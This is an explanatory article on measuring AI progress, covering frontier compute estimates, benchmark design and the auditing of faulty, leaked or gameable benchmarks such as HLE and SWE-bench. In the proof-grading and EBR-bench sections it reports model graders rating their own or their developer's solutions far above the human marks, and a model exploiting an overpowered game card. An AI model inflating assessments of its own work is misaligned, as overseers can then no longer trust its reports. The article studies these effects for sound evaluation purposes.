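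The opposite bias is also possible. Analysts put more effort into estimating runs that look like records than runs that look ordinary, so secretive companies' ordinary runs are missing from the list more often. That would make the average known frontier run larger than the true average. Nobody can tell from the list alone which effect is stronger.

### Spending, chip sales and data centres

Companies that want to sell shares find it harder to keep their accounts secret than their training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing by about 3x per year.

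Two news reports on Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator allow a check. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, put compute costs at 58% of revenue for the quarter, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, gave revenue as $17 billion, which puts compute costs at $9.9 billion. The growth rate also holds up, because going from $433 million to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in about three years means multiplying by a little over 4 each year.

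A dollar buys more computation each year, so compute should grow faster than spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that its compute grew faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Ownership records would omit most of this growth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers mainly rent capacity in other companies' data centres, so Epoch AI estimates what each developer uses rather than what it owns.

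Chip sales give a worldwide total for computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists financial reports and company disclosures among the sources for its sales database. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Chip counts alone understate growth. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, but their total computing power doubled.

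The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, show up in the company's accounts. Sales are also an imperfect measure of use, because chips take time to install and some may never run.

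Data centres are the most visible of these inputs. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track their construction, power use and computing capacity, which can reveal an expansion well before anyone trains a model there. In an earlier survey of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled.

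The size of a site also sets a rough upper limit on the compute its owner could use for a training run there. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, it would produce about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026, Epoch AI described another site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as the world's largest. The hardware for a larger run therefore exists, but whoever controls it has either used it for something else or not disclosed the run.

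### Capacity to run agents

Much of that hardware runs finished models for customers and for the companies' own staff, and peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how well a chip does this. To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. For a model with 50 billion active parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, that means reading 50 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take about 0.05 milliseconds at full speed. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users with each pass, but each user's conversation also takes up memory and has to be read again for every new token. Agents increase this memory load because they build up long records of what they have done as they work through long tasks.

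Epoch AI therefore built an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with the chip sales data. Capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models as agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in the usual way, by 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of arithmetic capacity thus came with about 1.8 times as much capacity for running agents as a year earlier.

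That is plausible given recent chip shipments. Epoch AI separately found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped (the rate at which they can read data) grew 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. The 4.6 figure is an estimate of what the chips could do, not a measure of how many tokens anyone generated, and a different kind of workload would give a different number.

### Is the final training run still a good indicator?

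Training compute is a good guide to capability when the differences in compute are large. Over a decade or more, models trained with a thousand times more compute have been far more capable, and no other input has such a long record. Among current frontier models, though, the compute used in the final training run is a poor guide to which model is best.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Anthropic's chief science officer had said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that applies to Fable 5.2, it outscored GPT-6 Astra, which was trained with over nine times as much compute. But he said only "most", and Fable 5.2 is an obvious candidate for an exception.

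GPT-5 is better evidence because the comparison is within one company. Its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total compute for development had probably gone up. Anyone who followed only the largest known runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling down.

The growth rates are less conclusive. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest known training run grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, somewhat slower than its compute spending. But the two models are only a year and a half apart, so a threefold error in either compute estimate could put the true annual factor anywhere between 1.3 and 5.

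Each company's total compute is now the better series for tracking how much computation goes into frontier AI. It covers experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, and it keeps growing when a company makes several medium-sized models instead of one huge one. However, it can't be assigned to a particular model, and it includes the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI separated compute for research and development from other compute in its breakdown of three AI companies' spending, but it had to rely partly on press reports of Anthropic's own projections.

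## Designing a benchmark: tasks, difficulty and scoring

Training compute has a true value, even when nobody outside the company knows it, whereas a benchmark score depends on the choices of the people who built the test. The same model might score 80% on one set of items and 20% on a harder set.

### The ability to be measured

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring a model from measuring it. It compares a score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which is just a number until someone knows how mercury expands with heat. The paper follows the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who considers a test valid if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. For example, a test of mathematical reasoning that uses textbook exercises no longer measures reasoning alone if some models have memorised the textbook.

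A benchmark is easier to design well when its target is narrow. Designers can test fairly directly whether a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions correctly. Its ability to "do science" is more interesting, but writing test items for that is much harder.

### Sources of tasks

Existing exams are the easiest source of benchmark tasks. Their problems are well tested, human results already exist, and a yearly exam supplies new problems that no model has trained on. But exam writers set the difficulty for human students, and the best models now get top marks on many exams.

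Designers can also pay experts to write new questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name (HLE), with 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Unpublished research is a third source. For the second round of First Proof, a 2026 mathematics test, ten researchers each supplied a problem that they had solved in their own work but not yet published.

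In MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, the model gets an existing program's documentation and a copy it can run, but no source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right answers, so almost any command-line program can become a task. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, MirrorCode's developer Tom Adamczewski says models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. His colleague Greg Burnham recommends trying a few hard sample tasks by hand before building the rest.

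### The spread of difficulty

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives a way to compare tests with different mixes of difficulty. In the version that Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, describe, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply p rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. With a = 1, a model two units above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly.

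Each item contributes a²p(1 − p) of information about the model's ability, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly and a is how sharply that probability rises with ability. For a given a, the contribution is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for items that the model almost always gets right or wrong. The standard error of the ability estimate is at best 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all items.

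Suppose two tests each have 1,000 items, all with a = 1. Every item in the first test has difficulty 0, while the second has 200 items at each of the difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. For a model of ability 0, each item in the first test contributes 0.25 to the test's information, so the total is 250 and the standard error is 1/√250 ≈ 0.06.

| Model's ability | Equal difficulty: expected score | Equal difficulty: standard error | Spread difficulty: expected score | Spread difficulty: standard error |
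| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.24 | 87% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 97% | 0.20 |

The equal-difficulty test is better at separating models near ability 0. A gap of 0.2 between two such models is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is enough to be fairly confident about which is better. On the spread test, the same gap is only 1.4 standard errors, and the test would need about 2,500 items to match the equal-difficulty test's precision. The spread test is better near ability 4, where a gap of 0.5 is 3.1 standard errors, compared with 1.5 on the equal-difficulty test.

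The choice of difficulties also changes the shape of a trend. Suppose the best model's ability rises steadily by two units a year, from −4 to 4. Its yearly scores on the equal-difficulty test are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, which looks like a sudden leap and then a plateau. On the spread test they are 13%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87%.

A test whose tasks are equally difficult therefore suits a comparison of this year's models, and a test with a wide range of difficulty suits a record meant to last several years. Some kinds of task make a wide range easy to build. MirrorCode's programs range from trivial utilities to about 100,000 lines of code, and the best model scored 56% in July 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Video games often come with difficulty levels. On SpireClimb, based on the card game Slay the Spire, leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20%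 at the hardest, according to Benjamin Ou's staff page at Epoch AI.

### Choosing items because models fail them

HLE's developers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed, and human reviewers cut these down to the final set. Filtering out questions that models can already answer leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but it makes the first scores low by construction. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 8.0%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors (2026) acknowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that such low scores are "partially by design".

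A small example shows why the later rise is hard to interpret. Model A answers half of 1,000 candidate questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so it would score 45% on the whole pool. The designer asks it each question once and removes those it gets right. On average, 100 questions from the first half and 450 from the second remain. When model A takes this filtered test, it scores (80 + 45) / 550 = 23%. Model B would also score 45% on the whole pool, but the questions it is good at are unrelated to the ones A is good at, so it still scores 45% on the filtered test. The filtered test therefore makes B look about twice as good as A.

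Part of the rise after a filtered benchmark's release can therefore come from newer models failing on different questions. Filtering with several models reduces the effect, because the surviving questions are more likely to be hard for all models, but some of it remains. In HLE's case, the rise from a few percent to GPT-5's 25.3% is the least certain part. The later rise to 55.5%, the score of Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, is better evidence of progress, because neither GPT-5 nor Fable 5 existed when the organisers chose the questions. (Artificial Analysis uses only the text questions, and most of HLE has been public since its release, so even that comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

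Benchmark developers still commonly select tasks that current models find hard. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, but kept only the hardest groups after leading models did well. It reports that difficulty was measured with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so readers can allow for the bias against those three when comparing them with newer models.

Filters of this kind also let faulty items through, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that flawed items and grading procedures in physics benchmarks made published scores substantially understate the models' abilities. One partial safeguard is to drop items that almost every model fails, as *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) does when selecting hard items for models that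 handle images.

Designers can instead filter questions by testing them on people. On the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of science questions from 2023, experts score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with web access. Human filtering can't guarantee that models will do badly, but it doesn't lower the scores of any particular model. Burnham judges that GPQA took about two years to saturate, longer than most benchmarks.

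### Answer formats in mathematics

In the simplest mathematics benchmarks, each answer is a number, which a program compares with the answer key. GSM8K (2021) consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH consists of competition problems. The AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems a year with whole-number answers from 000 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Checking the answers takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

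By 2025, leading models had effectively solved GSM8K and MATH and nearly solved the AIME. Developers of the best models have since mostly stopped reporting scores on these tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. FrontierMath's problems are far more difficult, but even its hardest tier is nearly solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on it.

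A correct numerical answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid, because a model can spot a pattern in small cases and guess that it continues. Many other problems ask for a proof and have no numerical answer to check.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Eleven models attempted each problem four times, and two experienced competitors marked each solution out of 7. Models that rivalled top human contestants on the AIME did badly. The best averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so requiring written proofs explains only part of the drop.

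Human marking is slow, so Petrov and colleagues also gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and had them grade the same proofs. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. o4-mini came much closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer. Model graders need checking against human marks before use, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) built a set of 435 expert-graded solutions for that purpose.

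Scores had risen by July 2025, when Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to the Himalaya Times (2025). A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

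First Proof applied the format to research problems. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and rated each one as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. Vetting the answers to the ten problems took 30 mathematicians. In June 2026, the best of four systems solved six of the problems. The rules excluded unreleased models, and GPT-6 Astra had not yet been released.

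Software can check a proof if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, which gives more certainty than any human referee can. But someone has to translate the problem into that language first, and the checker can't verify that the translation means the same as the original. Petrov and colleagues also objected that a small slip makes the checker reject a proof that a human would mark as nearly complete.

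### The scoring rule

Human olympiad markers give partial credit, but a proof checker doesn't. On tasks with many steps, this can greatly change how much a model appears to improve. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model's success rate on each rises from 80% to 95%. Its average score rises from 80% to 95% if each step earns a point, but from 11% to 60% if it must get all ten right.

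Pass-or-fail scoring makes sense when half-finished work is useless, but it can hide early progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. Scoring the results as useful or not made the ability seem to appear suddenly, but a finer scale showed steady improvement years earlier.

The scoring rule also has to specify how many attempts count. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each of two independent attempts has a 75% chance of getting credit if the better attempt counts.

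### Tasks that are easy to grade are easy to train on

A program that scores a benchmark automatically can also grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and developers can train on thousands of similar tasks instead of the benchmark's own items. Barber and Denain write in Epoch AI's newsletter that such tasks have become central to how the leading companies train models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

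Benchmark designers and AI developers both prefer tasks that a program can grade, so benchmark scores probably rise faster than ability on other work, such as choosing a good research question.

In the 2025 olympiad proofs, many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof, a habit they had learned from training on numerical problems. In one solution, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, then boxed only the number 2. But olympiad scores jumped a few months later, which shows that the gap can close quickly. Either the skills carried over from numerical problems or developers found ways to grade proofs during training. Proofs are either valid or not, so I don't expect progress to be as fast in work where experts disagree about what is good.

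Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests judging AI work the way professions already judge their own, for example by submitting AI-written papers to a conference. Such tests are slower and messier, but harder for developers to turn into training tasks.

### Items, people and secrecy

More items reduce the effect of luck. For a model that gets half the items right, the standard error of the score is √(0.25/n), which is 9 percentage points for the AIME's 30 problems, 3.6 for the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset and 1 for HLE's 2,500. With only six problems, Petrov and colleagues could separate the best four models from most of the others but couldn't rank the models within either group. Designers often accept a small number of items because a few realistic tasks can be more informative than thousands of short questions, and each task takes far more work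 to write, run and grade.

A human baseline gives a benchmark score a point of comparison, but it depends largely on which people are chosen. On GPQA, a score of 50% is well below that of experts and well above that of skilled non-experts. Some benchmarks record how long experts take instead of how well they score. First Proof has no measured human baseline. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) compares the AI systems with top mathematicians, but no mathematician took the test. Each problem came from someone who had already solved it, so the way the problems were chosen guaranteed the human score of ten out of ten.

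Publishing every item lets anyone find mistakes and repeat the results, but the items can then end up in training data. A fully private test avoids most of that risk, but outsiders have to trust the designer. Many benchmarks, including HLE, publish one part and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the public part than on held-out items of equal difficulty, it has probably trained on the public ones. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that this comparison works only while the held-out set stays private. Running a closed model on it usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. First Proof avoided the problem by testing the models before publishing the questions, which works only once for each set of questions.

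### EBR-bench: testing whether models learn

Most benchmarks test each item independently. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, launched in July 2026, tests whether a model gets better with practice. The model plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that the model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies. It plays ten times and can take notes. Its score is the better result from the last two games, out of 21 objectives.

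Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) initially found almost no learning. Scores stayed flat over as many as 30 games, far below an expert player's 20 objectives. Newer models outscored older ones only because they started out better, so the headline score alone would have wrongly suggested progress in learning.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a direct measure of how much practice helps, which Epoch AI added later. Epoch AI runs the model again with only two games, both scored, and subtracts that result from the ten-game score. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

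Another weakness was that one very powerful card let a model bypass much of the strategy the benchmark was meant to test. GPT-6 Astra exploited this card to get a perfect score in over half its attempts. Epoch AI banned the card in September and found that this made little difference to several other models. The ban makes the benchmark a better measure of learning, but Epoch AI introduced it in response to the best model's success.

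Banning the card also affects the comparison with humans. Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under similar conditions in July and August, when the card was still legal, and the best of them used it. The chart now compares models that can't use the card with people who could, so it probably understates how well Astra does against the best human.

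## Checking a benchmark: wrong answers, leaked items and shortcuts

Even benchmarks written by experts contain mistakes, and people find many of the mistakes only after models have taken the test. Different faults show up differently in the results.

| Fault | Effect on scores | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer in the key | Too low | Strong models agree on an answer that isn't in the key |
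| Tests stricter than the task | Too low | Experts judge failed solutions correct |
| Tests that miss errors | Too high | An unfinished solution passes |
| Guessable answers | Too high | A model beats chance without seeing the question |
| Leaked items | Too high | Scores drop on new items of equal difficulty |
| Answers available online | Too high | Scores jump when the model can search the web |
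| Wrong ability measured | Misleading | Scores rise here but not on other tests of the same ability |

### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a share e of the items has a faulty key. A model's true success rate is p, and on the faulty items it matches the key at a rate q. Its observed score is

(1 − e)p + eq

With e = 10% and q = 0, even a perfect model scores only 90%.

| True success rate | Observed score | True error rate | Observed error rate |
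| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 72% | 20% | 28% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The model at 99% makes a fifth as many mistakes as the one at 95%, but its observed error rate is only a quarter lower. Progress seems to stall just below 90%, which is easy to mistake for a limit of the models.

In practice q is usually above zero. A model sometimes picks the same wrong option as the key on a multiple-choice question, and on an ambiguous question it may guess the answer the writer intended. If it has memorised the key, q can approach 100%. A score well above 1 − e is therefore a sign that the model has seen the answers or that the estimate of e is too high.

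MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 covering 57 subjects, has such a ceiling. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of the test was faulty, with errors in 57% of the virology questions. That puts the ceiling at about 93.5%. If GPT-4.1 never matched a faulty answer key, its score of 90.2% would mean it answered about 96% of the sound questions correctly. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

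### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's filter kept only questions that leading models failed, which raised the share with wrong answer keys. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 22% of the 13,000 questions that remained. Human reviewers then had to catch them, but Phan and colleagues say reviewers weren't expected to verify a solution fully if it would take more than five minutes.

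Estimates of the remaining error rate vary. Phan and colleagues audited a sample of 200 questions, fixed the kinds of problem they found, and audited another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and human experts. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation.

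HLE's organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found disagreement on 18%. That figure rises to 25% if a question counts as disputed when just one expert dissents. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% therefore comes from the rule for settling disputes. Multiple reviewers and a reply from the question's author help, because some answers depend on a decades-old paper that a single reviewer may not know.

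In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many revisions only corrected the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. One wrong answer was for a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was below 1 because of small numerical differences in hardware calculations, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 1.

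Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised version | Corrected items, original | Corrected items, revised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

The overall gain should equal the share of items that were corrected times the gain on those items, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on corrected items gives that share. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, and the result is the same using GPT-5.2's gains.

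The corrections narrowed Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9, but the simple version of the formula, which uses the same q for every model, predicts a wider lead. On the corrected items, Gemini's answers had matched the original key more often than GPT-5.2's. Gemini may have made the same mistakes as the question writers, or their answers may have been in its training data. Some of the original answers may also have been right, with only the wording needing correction.

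The gains may be overstated because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find faulty items and propose repairs, which made items where models disagreed with the key more likely to be corrected. Even so, models have less room to improve on HLE than a maximum of 100% would imply. With 15% to 26% of items faulty, a model that never matches a faulty key could score at most about 74% to 85%, compared with the best score cited earlier of 55.5%.

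### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Less than two years later, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the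 tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If models can't pass them, the highest possible score is about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score.

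To test other developers' models too, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to do so. This shows that the tasks had leaked, but not how much the leak raised each model's score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249, or 34%. A model that failed all 249 could score at most 66%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 42% of them. Some had tests lenient enough to accept an incomplete fix, but reviewers gave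 that as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, too few to account for all the broken tasks the model passed. It must also have passed some tasks with other faults, either by inferring the missing requirements from the surrounding code or by remembering the fix.

### Detecting leaked items

Contamination means a benchmark's items or answers were in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the scores.

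One way to check for leaked items is to write a new test of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, which is a set of grade-school math word problems. Yi-6B-Chat scored 43.7% on the old test and 35.7% on the new one, and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.2% and 69.0%. Other models showed almost no gap. The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, and an answer key with fewer errors on the new test could hide part of the drop. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid.

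A test can also consist entirely of questions newer than the model. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place and marks any model released later. It found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 AIME, but models also did very well on newer competitions, so memorisation can't account for most of their ability. However, each competition has few questions, and difficulty varies from year to year. A lower score on a newer competition is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless the difficulty of the two competitions can be compared in some other way, such as by human contestants' scores.

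Comparing public items with held-out ones needs no new questions, but it can miss a large effect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had never seen, so comparing the two would have shown almost no difference. Scores on a related test barely changed, but that test is a weak control because the model was close to guessing on it.

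Comparing scores on public questions with scores on reworded versions can also understate how much a model gained from leaked questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately trained four models on 100 benchmark questions. The models gained 25 points on the original wording and 19 points on reworded versions they had never seen. An auditor who compared the two would find only the 6-point difference and miss about three-quarters of the gain. That share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

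Training on leaked benchmark items can raise a model's scores substantially. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. When trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so a high score alone doesn't show whether a model was trained on leaked items.

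That experiment used exact copies, which developers try to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded copies. They found equivalents of every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, which they estimated to be a realistic rate, scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 10–11 points.

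But they found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so the 10–11 points measure how much such a leak could raise a score, not how much Olmo's own score is inflated. MBPP's exercises are also very basic. One is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which almost any large collection of code will contain. Practising such exercises is an ordinary part of learning to program, but it makes MBPP a poor test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

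### Shortcuts

Guessing is the simplest shortcut. If a model knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, GPT-2's 32.4% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about 10% of the answers. Models can often do better than blind guessing by ruling out implausible options. Designers can check for this by giving a model the options without the question. Any score above chance shows that the options contain clues to the answer.

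For programming tasks, the equivalent check is to submit a solution known to be incomplete, or one that does nothing, and see whether it passes. Tests that are too lenient are easy to overlook because nobody complains when a solution passes. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, human reviewers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

Models with web access may look up the answer. Phan and colleagues searched for HLE questions that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, then removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scores for frontier models hardly changed. The risk is greater for SWE-bench tasks, because the original fixes are public and an agent with internet access may find one during the test. Designers can block internet access or read the record of the agent's actions.

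### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A benchmark with a correct answer key and no leaked items can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so a high score supports a claim about that ability only if a model can't do well without it.

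*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review doesn't show whether practice has improved since.

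Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for skills that could distort the result. For example, a model may know the answer but fail because it can't follow the strict format a benchmark requires. They also warn about reusing human exams. The AIME, for instance, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large ones.

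Another check is whether a benchmark's scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. In the MuSR experiment they did not, as scores improved by 20 points on one reasoning test but not at all on a related one. Bean and colleagues found that only 35% of papers compared their benchmark with similar ones.

### Using AI to find the faults

Checking every item by hand is slow and expensive, so auditors increasingly use software to choose which ones experts should review. If one ability explains most of the scores, strong models should do better than weak ones on each item, and an item where weak models do better may have a wrong answer key. The method in *Fantastic Bugs* uses models' answers to flag suspicious items, and in the best case experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

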